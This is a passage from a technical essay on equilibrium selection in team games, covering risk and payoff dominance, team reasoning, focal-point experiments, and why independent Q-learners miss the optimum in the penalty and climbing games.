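This contradicts Garrido-Merchán's statement that payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict in a two-action version of the penalty game. In that game, both players receive $K > 0$ if they choose action 1, 0 if they choose action 0, and $-P$ if their actions differ. The payoff-dominant equilibrium is also risk dominant, because its product of deviation losses is $(K+P)^2$, compared with $P^2$ for the other equilibrium.

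A heavy penalty does make the comparison close. A player should choose action 1 if the partner does so with probability above

$$\frac{P}{K+2P}.$$

With $K = 10$ and $P = 1{,}000$, that is 49.75%. The figure approaches one half as the penalty grows but never reaches it.

Garrido-Merchán also argues that noisy independent learners in cooperative tasks settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium instead of the best one. The supporting calculation is for a stag hunt, in which the hunters' payoffs can differ. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) notes that population models often favor the risk-dominant equilibrium when agents are risk-neutral. In a two-player team game with two actions, however, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the best one, so the argument implies that the learners will settle on the best outcome.

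Even when the two criteria agree, people may not follow them. *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium* reports that only half the subjects in a two-player, two-action laboratory game chose the action belonging to the equilibrium that was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant.

### A third player

The proof relies on both equilibria having the same two mismatches as neighbors, which is no longer true with three players. Suppose each chooses A or B, and the common payoff depends only on how many choose A:

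| Players choosing A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Common payoff** | 9 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Everyone choosing A is the best equilibrium, but a player who leaves it loses only 5, while a player who leaves the equilibrium worth 9 loses 9. Multiplying the three players' losses gives 125 for the best equilibrium and 729 for the other, so this comparison favors the worse equilibrium.

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten replaced the product with a two-stage calculation called the *tracing procedure*. It starts with players who know that one of two equilibria is the solution but not which. Each player assigns probability $z$ to the others playing the first equilibrium and $1-z$ to the second, then chooses a best response. Nobody knows anyone else's $z$, so everyone treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This gives a preliminary forecast of each player's action. The players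 then best respond to a blend of the forecast and one another's actual plans, and the weight on the plans rises gradually from 0 to 1. The equilibrium they reach risk-dominates the other.

In the three-player game, A is better than B only if $5z > 9(1-z)$, or $z > 9/14$. The forecast is therefore that each player chooses A with probability 5/14. Against two such partners, B earns about 0.8 more than A, so every player plans to choose B, and nothing later in the procedure changes that. Payoff dominance selects the equilibrium that pays 10 and risk dominance selects the one that pays 9, so the criteria can disagree even when all players receive the same payoff.

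### A third action

In the climbing game, the simple product of deviation losses still favors the optimum. If the players could use only the actions belonging to the two equilibria, each would lose 41 by deviating alone from the equilibrium worth 11 and 37 by deviating alone from the one worth 7, so the products are $41^2 = 1{,}681$ and $37^2 = 1{,}369$. The product favors the higher-paying of any two strict equilibria in a two-player team game, because ignoring all other actions leaves a two-by-two team game.

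But ignoring the other actions isn't always valid. Van Damme (1990) explains in *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories* that the product gives the same answer as the tracing procedure if no third action is a best response to a mixture of the two equilibria. When this condition holds for every pair, risk dominance ranks the strict equilibria of a two-player team game by their payoffs. This ranking also rules out cycles like the one van Damme demonstrates in a game with three equilibria, where A risk dominates B, B risk dominates C, and C risk dominates A.

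The penalty game meets the condition when we compare either equilibrium worth 10 with the one worth 2. The products are 100 and 4, whatever the value of the penalty $k$.

The climbing game fails it. If player 2 chooses b0 with probability $z$ and b1 otherwise, player 1's actions are worth

$$a_0:\; 41z - 30, \qquad a_1:\; 7 - 37z, \qquad a_2:\; 0.$$

The third action is best whenever $z$ lies between about 0.19 and 0.73. For player 2, b2 is best over an even wider range, from about 0.03 to 0.77. The tracing procedure therefore starts from these forecasts:

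| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | 26.8% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| **Player 2** | 23.4% | 3.2% | 73.4% |

The best responses to them are a2 and b2, the corner worth 5. As the players put more weight on each other's actual plans, player 1 switches to a1 at a weight of about 0.86, because a1 earns 6 against b2. Player 2 switches to b1 at about 0.91, and the procedure ends at 7. Players who start in the corner and improve the payoff one at a time take the same route from 5 to 6 to 7.

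So risk dominance in its full form picks 7 in the climbing game, while the comparison of 1,681 with 1,369 picks 11. Harsanyi and Selten's theory as a whole still selects 11, since payoff dominance takes priority. For anyone trying to understand learning agents, the lesson is that the two equilibria alone can't explain why a team misses the optimum. These are the average payoffs against a partner who picks each action a third of the time:

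| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | −6.3 | −5.7 | 1.7 |
| **Player 2** | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 |

Each player does best with their third action when the other acts at random, although that action belongs to neither pure equilibrium. Learners who begin by exploring at random are therefore biased towards it, which researchers call *relative overgeneralisation*.

A strictly dominated action, which no sensible player would use, can still affect equilibrium selection. *Equilibrium selection in coordination games* gives an example in which such an action changes the outcome of the selection process, which can end at a profile that is both payoff-dominated and risk-dominated.

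### Potential functions

A different criterion always favors the best outcome in a team game. A function $\Phi$ on joint actions is a *potential* if, whenever one player changes action, $\Phi$ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff:

$$\Phi(a_i', a_{-i}) - \Phi(a_i, a_{-i}) = u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) - u_i(a_i, a_{-i}).$$

In a common-payoff game, the payoff function is itself a potential, so the joint action with the highest potential is the optimum. The stag hunt also has a potential, given by the table above with entries 1, 2, 0 and 0, but it is highest at (Hare, Hare).

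The two-action proof uses only the losses from deviating, so it also works with $\Phi$ in place of the common payoff. In every two-player, two-action game with a potential and two strict equilibria, the equilibrium with the higher potential is therefore risk-dominant. With more players or actions, the two criteria can disagree, as they do in the three-player game and the climbing game.

Potentials matter because their maximisers can be robust to small doubts about payoffs. Atsushi Kajii and Stephen Morris call an equilibrium *robust* if every version of the game in which the payoffs are almost always the original ones has an equilibrium with nearly the same behavior. Takashi Ui proved in *Robust Equilibria of Potential Games* (2001) that a unique potential maximiser is robust to one kind of doubt, where each player either has the original payoffs and knows it or has an action that is always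 best for them. Morris and Ui extended the method in 2005 to more general potentials and to sets of equilibria.

The proof is short for a team. Suppose that in the climbing game there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that at least one player will stick to a fixed action whatever the other does. The players may have private hints about whether this has happened. The plan for the ordinary players with the highest average payoff in the table is an equilibrium, because no ordinary player can gain by changing only their own part of it.

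This plan does at least as well as having the ordinary players always choose a0 and b0, which falls short of 11 by at most $41\varepsilon$ on average, because the worst cell is −30. But each time play lands in any cell other than (a0, b0), the payoff falls short of 11 by at least 4. The probability of landing in another cell is therefore at most

$$\frac{41\,\varepsilon}{4} \approx 10.3\,\varepsilon.$$

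If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, the players are at (a0, b0) about 99% of the time. Doubts this small can't force a team away from the optimum, but the equilibrium worth 7 may also remain, because the theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists.

### Global games

Uncertainty about payoffs can also leave only one outcome. In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme study players who each observe the payoffs with a small private error. They prove that in two-player, two-action games, the players choose the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink, provided that each action is dominant for some of the possible payoffs. When the players have identical payoffs, this is also the best equilibrium, by the two-action proof.

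An example shows how sharing payoffs changes the result. Two colleagues can each work on a joint project, which yields 4 if both work on it and nothing otherwise, or do a separate job that yields $\theta$. In the team version both receive the total. In the private version they split the 4 and keep what they earn from separate jobs. Each cell gives the common payoff first and the private payoffs in brackets:

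| | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint** | 4 (2, 2) | $\theta$ (0, $\theta$) |
| **Separate** | $\theta$ ($\theta$, 0) | $2\theta$ ($\theta$, $\theta$) |

In both versions, joint work is the better equilibrium if $\theta$ is between 0 and 2. Now suppose $\theta$ could take any value in a wide range and each colleague sees it with a small error.

In the team version, a colleague who sees a value clearly above 4 does the separate job regardless of the partner. One who sees slightly less than 4 thinks the partner is about as likely as not to have seen a higher value, and so expects the partner to do a separate job with probability of at least about one half. That is enough to make the separate job better. The same reasoning then applies to slightly lower values, and so on downwards. From the other end, joint work is dominant when $\theta$ is negative, and the argument spreads upwards.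 The two chains meet at the value where even odds leave a colleague indifferent:

$$\text{team: } \tfrac12\cdot 4 + \tfrac12\,\theta = \tfrac12\,\theta + \tfrac12\cdot 2\theta, \;\text{ so } \theta = 2; \qquad \text{private: } \tfrac12\cdot 2 + \tfrac12\cdot 0 = \theta, \;\text{ so } \theta = 1.$$

When $\theta$ is between 1 and 2, colleagues who keep their own earnings do separate jobs, although both would get more from joint work. Colleagues who share everything switch to separate work exactly when it becomes better for the team. Someone who turns up alone for joint work gets nothing in the private version but still receives the partner's $\theta$ in the team version.

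The approach also favors the optimum in the three-player game. With symmetric errors, a player at the borderline considers it equally likely that 0, 1 or 2 partners will choose A. The expected payoff is then $(0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5$ for A and $(9 + 0 + 5)/3 \approx 4.7$ for B. The intermediate payoffs cancel, so the difference is always one third of the payoff gap between the two equilibria. Carlsson and van Damme found a similar disagreement in stag hunts with many hunters, where uncertainty about payoffs selects the potential maximiser but Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance can select a different equilibrium.

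*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) uses a stricter measure for games with many actions. An equilibrium is *p-dominant* if each player's action is a best response whenever the player thinks the others will play their parts with probability at least $p$. The paper proves that an equilibrium is the only possible outcome if its $p$ is below the *belief potential*, a number that depends on how the players' information is structured.

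In the climbing game, the equilibrium worth 11 needs a $p$ of about 0.77 and the one worth 7 needs about 0.97. The optimum ranks first because its $p$ is lower, but each player must still be about 77% sure that the partner will play their part of it before a0 and b0 are safe choices whatever else the partner might do. The argument from potentials doesn't require such confidence, because it concerns only whether some equilibrium lies near the optimum, not whether there are others.

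### Payoff dominance as an axiom

Harsanyi and Selten's decision to rank payoff dominance first was controversial, and they conceded in their book's postscript that their arguments for it were inconclusive. Robert Aumann had raised an objection with them based on promises, which he published in 1990 as *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*. Suppose each hunter promises the other before the hunt to choose Stag. A hunter who secretly intends to choose Hare also wants the partner to choose Stag, because the hunter then gets 3 instead of 2. Both kinds of hunter would make the promise, so hearing it gives the partner no reason to believe it.

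This argument fails when payoffs are identical. In the climbing game, a player who intends a1 wants the partner to choose b1, which gives both 7. If the player falsely promised a0, a partner who believed it would choose b0, and both would get −30. In general, because payoffs are shared, the partner's best reply to the action a player intends is also best for that player, so neither gains by lying. The partner could still ignore a promise, but not because a player who intended something else would have made the same one.

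Another objection is that a subgroup may break an agreement. Suppose player 3 can either end a game with 1 for everyone or let players 1 and 2 choose between two equilibria. The first gives each player 2, and the second gives 3 each to players 1 and 2 and 0 to player 3. All three prefer 2 each to stopping, but once player 3 has let the game continue, players 1 and 2 would rather choose the second equilibrium. In a team, no subgroup can gain by abandoning the best outcome, because nobody can get more than the highest common payoff.

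Harsanyi later gave up the priority of payoff dominance. His *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995) measures the strength of each player's incentive to use each strategy, uses these measures to estimate the probability that each equilibrium will emerge, and selects the most probable one. A theory based on incentives selects the same equilibrium in the stag hunt and its team version, whereas payoff dominance selects a different one in each.

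Within team games that difference largely disappears. If every change of action by a single player produces the same gain or loss in two common-payoff games, their payoffs differ only by a constant, because a series of such changes connects any two cells. Incentives therefore determine which equilibrium is best, but not how to weigh those incentives when selecting one. The tracing procedure also works from incentives, yet in the climbing game it ends at the equilibrium with payoff 7 rather than the best one.

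One objection to payoff dominance applies fully to teams. Payoff dominance is an assumption about what players expect from each other, and it doesn't follow from each player choosing a best response. A player who expects b1 does best by choosing a1, even though both players would prefer the payoff of 11. Harsanyi and Selten accepted this in 1988 and concluded that anyone who considers payoff dominance essential to rationality has to include it in their definition of rationality.

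## What reason does a rational player have to choose the better equilibrium?

The table from state 2 of the entry game, with its actions renamed, shows why Harsanyi and Selten thought payoff dominance had to be added to the definition of rationality:

| | High | Low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 10 | 0 |
| **Low** | 0 | 4 |

This is a *Hi-Lo* game, which Gold and Sugden (2007) define in *Theories of Team Agency* as one in which two players choose from the same list of labels. They receive the same positive payoff if they choose the same label and nothing otherwise, and one label pays more than all the others. In laboratory versions with neutral labels, the overwhelming majority of people choose High, and most people find the choice obvious. Yet nobody can derive this choice from the standard assumptions of game theory.

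### The regress

If player 2 chooses High with probability $q$, player 1's expected payoff is $10q$ from High and $4(1-q)$ from Low. High is better when $q$ exceeds 2/7, or about 29%, so player 1 needs a reason to think player 2 is more likely than that to choose it. Knowing that player 2 is rational isn't enough, because a rational player 2 chooses High only if she thinks player 1 is likely enough to choose it, which depends on what she thinks player 1 expects of her, and so on.

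*Common knowledge* of rationality means that both players are rational, both know this, both know that they both know it, and so on. This doesn't rule out Low. Player 1 may choose Low because he expects Low from player 2, who expects Low from him, and both are then making a best response. Within the theory, we also can't conclude that the players should choose High because they both prefer 10 to 4. As Gold and Sugden put it, "that 'because' has no standing in the formal theory".

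Treating the partner's two actions as equally likely, because nothing is known about them, favors High but leads to a contradiction. High is worth 5 and Low is worth 2 under this assumption, so a player should expect an equally rational partner to choose High for certain, not with even odds. The contradiction is harmless in Hi-Lo because High is also the best response to High. In the climbing game, the same reasoning leads the players to a2 and b2, but player 1 would rather play a1 if they expected b2.

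### Payoff dominance as part of rationality

If payoff dominance is part of rationality and this is common knowledge, each player expects High and the regress ends.

This definition of rationality stipulates that players choose the better equilibrium without giving either player a way to reason to that choice. If it were common knowledge that rational players choose the equilibrium that pays everyone less, they would coordinate just as reliably, and each would be making a best response.

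A defender can reply that players who follow payoff dominance earn 10, while players who follow the opposite rule earn 4. Michael Bacharach, an economist who worked on this problem, similarly judged a way of reasoning in games valid if it tends to bring success across a broad class of games. But the comparison assumes that both players follow the same rule, and a player who adopts the better rule alone gets 0. The defence therefore already depends on asking what the two players should do together.

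It is also hard to say where reasoning stops and convention begins. *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions* (Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm, 2017) studies common-payoff games in which the players all win or all lose, cannot communicate and share no conventions. Players can solve some of these games by reasoning alone. In one, three robbers carrying a ladder, a crowbar and a lantern scatter before agreeing how to enter a bakery. They need the ladder and the crowbar at the front door, or the ladder and the lantern at the basement. The robber with the crowbar can help only at the front door, and the one with the lantern only at the basement, so each goes to that entrance. The robber with the ladder then succeeds at either one.

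This solution uses only weak dominance, which doesn't help in Hi-Lo. Two strangers need no common language to follow the rule "choose the higher", because they can tell High from Low by the payoffs, but they could equally well follow "choose the lower". Goranko and colleagues conclude that the boundary between purely rational principles and other ways of coordinating is very hard to draw.

### Team reasoning

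The theory of *team reasoning*, which Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed from earlier work by the philosophers David Hodgson and Donald Regan, has each player ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" A team reasoner works out the best combination of actions for the group and then does her own part. Gold and Sugden write this as an inference from four premises:

1. I am a member of a group $S$.
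2. It is common knowledge in $S$ that every member identifies with $S$, which means thinking of the group as a single agent with a single objective.
3. It is common knowledge in $S$ that every member wants to maximise the payoff function $U$.
4. It is common knowledge in $S$ that one joint action, $A$, maximises $U$ and that no other does.

The conclusion is "I should choose my part of $A$." In Hi-Lo, $U$ is the common payoff and $A$ is (High, High), so each player chooses High. None of the premises is a forecast of the partner's action. In the climbing game, the same inference leads to the outcome worth 11. It gives no answer in the penalty game, where the fourth premise is false because two joint actions yield 10.

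### A different game or a different reasoner?

In Hi-Lo, making the players less selfish would not change the payoffs, since each player already wants exactly what the other wants. This is a problem for critics who suspect that team reasoning is ordinary individual reasoning with less selfish preferences. If they were right, changing the payoffs should produce the same result as team reasoning.

The stag hunt shows that unselfishness alone is not enough. Suppose each hunter cares only about the total catch. Adding up the payoffs gives this team game:

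| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 8 | 3 |
| **Hare** | 3 | 4 |

(Hare, Hare) is still an equilibrium, because the total falls from 4 to 3 if only one hunter switches to Stag. The hunters no longer have a conflict of interest, but their game is now very like Hi-Lo, and each still needs a reason to expect the other to choose Stag.

Gold and Sugden argue that team reasoning changes the unit of agency. The payoffs stay the same, but the player reasons as part of a larger agent, the team. In the prisoner's dilemma, individual reasoning leads to "I should defect" and team reasoning leads to "We should not both defect". They hold that these conclusions don't contradict each other, because the first assumes that I am the agent and the second that we are, and nobody can reason from both assumptions at once.

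Reasoning about how to achieve an objective takes for granted whose objective it is, so a player can't use it to decide whether to reason as an individual or as a member of the team. A player who keeps asking "What should I do?" rather than "What should we do?" makes no logical mistake. The theory therefore explains why it is rational for members of a team to choose High, but not why rational players must think of themselves as a team.

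Supporters of team reasoning mostly treat group identification as a matter of psychology. Bacharach suggested that people are more likely to identify with a group when the game has an equilibrium that is worse for everyone than another outcome. Others have pointed to games where no player is tempted to leave the best outcome, or where the players' payoffs rise and fall together. Hi-Lo meets all three conditions.

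The second premise may also bring back the regress, this time as a question about how the partner reasons. Suppose each player independently reasons as a team member with probability $\omega$ and otherwise plays Low. If team reasoners play High, the pair's average payoff is

$$10\,\omega^2 + 4(1-\omega)^2,$$

while if they play Low, the pair always gets 4. High is the better plan only if $\omega$ exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. The problem disappears if players who don't reason as a team choose at random, because High is then the better plan at any positive $\omega$.

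### Starting from an unreflective partner

*Level-k* theory stops the regress by giving it a starting point. A level-0 player doesn't think about the partner, and in most models chooses at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the related *cognitive hierarchy* theory, players respond to a mixture of all the levels below their own. In Hi-Lo, a level-1 player compares 5 with 2 and chooses High, and every higher level does the same.

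This works even if nobody chooses at random. As Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017) explain in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, researchers often assume that level-0 players exist only in the minds of level-1 players.

But level-1 players are then wrong about their partners, and Gold and Sugden find it unsatisfactory to explain such a simple choice by a failure of rationality. Their complaint is fair if level-k is meant to explain what rational players should do, but less fair if it is meant to describe what people do.

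For team games there is a further difficulty, because the outcome depends on the payoffs for mismatches. In the climbing game, the levels choose as follows:

| Level | Player 1 | Player 2 | Payoff when both are at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | a2 | b2 | 5 |
| **2** | a1 | b2 | 6 |
| **3 and above** | a1 | b1 | 7 |

Level-k reasoners get higher payoffs as their level rises, but no level plays a0 or b0. Their payoff stops rising at 7, whereas team reasoners get 11.

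Nicholas Bardsley and Aljaž Ule ran a test of this kind in 2017, using games in which the players' interests were perfectly aligned but the mismatches would keep level-k reasoners from the best outcome. According to Faillo and colleagues, the results supported team reasoning.

### Focal points

Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who can't communicate often coordinate on an option that stands out to all of them, now called a *focal point* or *Schelling point*. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York City. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Other places would have worked just as well, but this one was well known as a place to meet. In Hi-Lo, the larger payoff could make High stand out in the same way.

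However, prominence alone doesn't give a player a reason to choose an option. The player must also expect the partner to choose it, and the regress starts again. Level-k theorists answer that unreflective people are drawn to prominent options and that others anticipate this. Team reasoners compare rules that the pair could follow. Suppose two players see three blue squares and one red one, and win 10 if they choose the same square. If both follow the rule "choose a blue square", they match a third of the time and earn 3.3 on average. If both follow "choose the odd one out", they always earn 10. The choice between these rules is much like Hi-Lo, so explaining focal points this way requires solving Hi-Lo first.

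In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) studied how people use prominence. They asked some subjects to answer a series of questions however they liked, and rewarded others for giving the same answer as an unknown partner. The second group's answers matched much more often. An option has *primary salience* if it comes to a person's mind unprompted, and *secondary salience* if the person expects it to come to other people's minds.

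People don't always coordinate on the options they would pick for themselves. Faillo and colleagues cite experiments in which the only label with negative associations worked well as a focal point, although one would expect unreflective people to avoid it. Faillo and colleagues take this as a sign that players look for a solution that is good "for us" and use uniqueness to find it.

Other evidence counts against team reasoning. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked students in Chicago to choose between the labels "Sears Tower" and "AT&T Building". When the two players' payoffs were equal, they usually coordinated on Sears Tower, the more famous building. When each label paid a different player more, even slightly, they did no better than chance. Team reasoners should still have chosen Sears Tower, because it remained the best way to match. This obstacle can't arise in a team game,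 because the players always receive the same payoff.

### When the best plan is not the biggest number

Team reasoning and level-k both predict High in Hi-Lo, so experiments on that game can't distinguish them. Researchers have used games in which several options share the highest payoff. Suppose two players choose among three options that pay 10, 10 and 9 if they match and nothing otherwise, and no useful labels tell the two 10s apart. If both try for a 10, they match half the time and earn 5 on average, which is less than the 9 they would earn for certain by both choosing the 9. A team reasoner who sees this chooses the 9. A level-1 player assumes the partner chooses at random, so each option is equally likely to match and the player prefers a 10. Higher levels then choose a 10 too.

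*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) reports two experiments with games of this kind. A typical game had four options worth 10 and one worth 9. In Amsterdam, large majorities chose the option worth 9. In Nottingham, subjects chose all five options about equally often, which neither theory predicts.

The researchers suspected that other games the subjects played in between had influenced them. In those games, all the payoffs were equal and only the labels differed. In Amsterdam, the focal labels were odd ones out, which may have prompted subjects to see the 9 as the odd one out among the payoffs.

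Faillo and colleagues tested 126 students at the University of Trento in 2014. Each played 18 games with changing, anonymous partners and learned no results until the end, when one randomly chosen game determined their earnings. In each game they saw three circles containing payoffs in euros and earned something only if both players chose the same circle. Two of the games had identical payoffs:

| Payoffs for matching | Best plan for the team | Share who chose it |
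|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 11 | 11 | 96.0% |
| 10, 10, 9 | 9 | 13.5% |

In the second game, two randomly paired subjects could expect about €4, less than half of the €9 they would have earned if everyone had chosen the 9. Yet choosing a 10 was the better response to the others' choices. The 9 is better only when the partner is more than about 36% likely to choose it.

The same students often contradicted level-k when the payoffs weren't identical, although the results above might seem to favor it. In one game, one circle gave the first player €10 and the second €9, another reversed these payoffs, and the third gave both €9. Level-k players above level 0 never choose the third circle, because each has a circle that offers them €10. Yet 69% of the students chose it. As the only equal division, it gave them something to coordinate on.

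The researchers concluded that people use both kinds of reasoning and that the game affects which one they use. Subjects did not divide clearly into those who always used one kind and those who always used the other. The researchers also considered that many people might be naive team reasoners, who aim for the highest number without noticing that two options share it. More sophisticated partners would then have to avoid the 9 too. So people who ask what is best for the team can still fail if they don't consider which of the best outcomes they can actually reach.

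### Groups that fell to the worst equilibrium

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the best-known laboratory example of coordination failure. Groups of 14 to 16 people repeatedly chose an effort level from 1 to 7. In each round, a player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own.

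Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. Each player earns $1.30 if all choose 7 and 70 cents if all choose 1. But a player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 earns only 10 cents. The groups quickly fell to the lowest effort level. Later experiments on coordination games have had mixed results, and some economists argue that such coordination failures are the exception.

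The subjects were not playing a team game, because each paid for their own effort. Like a hunter in the stag hunt, a subject could protect their own earnings by making less effort, whatever the effect on the others.

Sharing the earnings equally would make the original game a team game without removing the bad equilibrium. In a group of 15 where everyone chooses 1, a player who switched to 7 alone would reduce each person's share by 4 cents. The player would lose 60 cents in the original game, but the smaller loss still makes the worst equilibrium strict.

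Removing the cost of effort also makes the payoffs identical, but it goes further by making 7 weakly dominate every other choice, so admissibility alone selects the best outcome. When van Huyck and colleagues ran this version, most subjects chose 7, though a single lower choice was still enough to reduce everyone's earnings.

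## Which equilibrium do independent learners reach?

Van Huyck's subjects knew how their choices would be rewarded, but most learning programs start without that information. They try actions and gradually favor those that have brought high rewards, so the equilibrium they reach depends on what their partners were doing while they learned.

### Two kinds of learner

*Q-learning* is the standard method of this type. In a game with one state, the learner keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ for each action $a$. After choosing $a$ and receiving reward $r$, it updates the estimate:

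$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,\big(r - Q(a)\big).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest reward. To choose actions, Claus and Boutilier used *Boltzmann exploration*, which picks action $a$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{Q(a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(b)/\tau}}.$$

When the temperature $\tau$ is high, all actions are about equally likely. As $\tau$ falls, the learner chooses the action with the highest estimate more often. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 0, it picks the one with the higher estimate 73% of the time at $\tau = 10$ and almost always at $\tau = 1$.

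An *independent learner* applies these rules to its own actions and ignores its partners. A *joint-action learner* observes what its partners do. It keeps an estimate for every joint action, along with the frequency $P_j(a_j)$ with which each partner $j$ has used each action. It then values its own action by averaging over those frequencies:

$$EV(a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} Q(a_i,a_{-i}) \prod_{j\ne i} P_j(a_j).$$

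Storing a value for every joint action takes a lot of memory. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, give the example of seven players with six actions each. Independent learners need 42 estimates per state in total, while a joint-action learner needs $6^7$, or 279,936.

### The 1998 experiments

Claus and Boutilier first tried a two-action game in which both players receive 10 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. Both kinds of learner soon coordinated, and joint-action learners did only slightly better than independent learners after the same number of rounds. Independent learners settled on each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials.

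Claus and Boutilier then ran the penalty game with penalties $k$ from 0 to −100, averaging over 100 trials. The larger the penalty, the less often joint-action learners reached one of the equilibria worth 10, and independent learners showed the same general pattern. At −100, Claus and Boutilier considered convergence to (a1, b1), worth 2, virtually assured. Against a partner who acts at random, a0 and a2 earn $(10+k)/3$ on average and a1 earns 2/3, so a0 and a2 look worse once $k$ is below −8. Lucky early rounds can still make a0 or a2 look good, more easily when the penalty is small.

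In the climbing game, the learners first settled in the corner worth 5. They then moved to 6 and, after a delay, to the equilibrium worth 7, as players do when they improve the payoff by changing actions one at a time. They stayed at 7 and never reached 11.

Claus and Boutilier also give conditions under which both kinds of learner almost surely reach a pure equilibrium. The learning rate must fall at a suitable pace, and the learners must keep trying every action while their rate of exploration falls toward zero. Leaving an equilibrium, good or bad, generally takes many exploratory moves close together, which becomes less and less likely as exploration declines.

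### Why observing joint actions helped so little

A joint-action learner stuck at (a1, b1) in the penalty game may have learned that (a0, b0) gives a reward of 10. But it weights that 10 by how often its partner has played b0, which is hardly ever. Its estimate of a0's value is therefore about the same as the one an independent learner gets by averaging its rewards directly. Learning the joint rewards makes a real difference only if the learner uses them in another way, for example by being optimistic about its partner.

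The frequency counts can even slow learning. Suppose player 2 in the climbing game has seen a2 1,000 times when player 1 switches to a1. Against a1, b1 earns 7 and b2 earns 6, but against a2, b1 earns 0 and b2 earns 5. Player 2 will prefer b1 only when a1 makes up more than five sixths of player 1's recorded actions, which takes another 5,000 rounds. Claus and Boutilier reported that learners did considerably better in initial experiments when they based their beliefs on recent rounds only.

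### Relative overgeneralisation

The learners in the climbing game began in the corner because of relative overgeneralisation. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) traces the term to work by Wiegand in 2004. Against a partner who acts at random, a0, a1 and a2 average −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7, so a0, the action needed for the best outcome, ranks last. More experience with a random partner doesn't change this ranking, because the estimates are already right for that partner.

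Staying at the optimum would be much easier than reaching it. If the players intend to play a0 and b0 but each chooses at random a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the time, a0 and b0 remain best responses until $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 52%.

Large penalties aren't necessary for the problem to occur. Wei and Luke give this example:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 5 | 6 |
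| **c** | 0 | 6 | 7 |

Against a random partner, the three actions earn 3.3, 3.7 and 4.3, so learners tend towards (c, c), which pays 7.

Wei and Luke also say that relative overgeneralisation requires at least three actions per player. This is true for two players. Suppose a two-action table has equilibria worth $a$ and $b$, where $a > b$, and mismatches worth $c$ and $d$. Against a random partner, the action from the better equilibrium has an average advantage of $(a+c-d-b)/2$ for one player and $(a+d-c-b)/2$ for the other. These add up to $a-b$, which is positive, so at least one player earns more on average from that action. With three players, however, two actions are enough. Suppose the common payoff is 9, 0, −10 or 10 when zero, one, two or three players choose A. Against random partners, A earns −2.5 on average and B earns −0.25, although the best outcome requires everyone to choose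 A.

### Other reasons for failing to coordinate

Matignon and colleagues list five problems for independent learners. One is having several optimal equilibria that clash, as in the penalty game. Three others make it hard for a learner to interpret its rewards:

- **Noise.** The game itself may pay different amounts for the same joint action.
- **Partners' exploration.** If each of $n$ players explores with probability $\varepsilon$, somebody explores with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. At 5% each, this is about 10% for two players and 64% for twenty.
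- **Changing partners.** Partners who are still learning alter what each action is worth. As Garrido-Merchán notes, an independent learner faces a Markov decision process when its partners' policies are fixed, but not while they are learning too.

The fifth problem, *shadowed equilibria*, is closely related to relative overgeneralisation. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if the worst payoff after a single player deviates is lower for the equilibrium than for that joint action. In the climbing game, a single player's deviation from either equilibrium can bring −30, while the worst result of deviating from the corner is 0, so the corner shadows both equilibria.

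Shadowing depends on worst-case payoffs and relative overgeneralisation on average payoffs, so the first can occur without the second. In the penalty game with $k=-5$, (a1, b1) shadows the two better equilibria, but the outer actions have higher average payoffs.

Averaging over more rounds reduces the effect of noise, and the effect of partners' exploration ends when they stop exploring, but relative overgeneralisation can occur even when learners know their expected payoffs exactly. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) demonstrates this in a small gridworld with two agents. The best outcome is for both to stay at position 2, but if one strays to a neighbouring position, they incur a penalty of −10. Staying at position 4 is a worse equilibrium but less sensitive to such mistakes. Ordinary risk-neutral learning concentrated on position 4 even though the experiment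 supplied exact values.

### How quickly exploration fades

Claus and Boutilier's pessimism about large penalties needs some qualification. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners on the penalty game with $k=-100$, starting at a temperature of 5,000 and multiplying it by a fixed factor each round. Each trial lasted 3,000 rounds, and they ran 1,000 trials for each factor:

| Factor per round | Rounds until the temperature falls to 1 | Trials that reached an optimum |
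|---|---|---|
| **0.9** | 81 | 0% |
| **0.99** | 847 | 61.7% |
| **0.995** | 1,699 | 84% |
| **0.997** | 2,835 | 96.6% |
| **0.998** | 4,254 | 73.4% |

With the last factor, the temperature was still about 12 when the trial ended.

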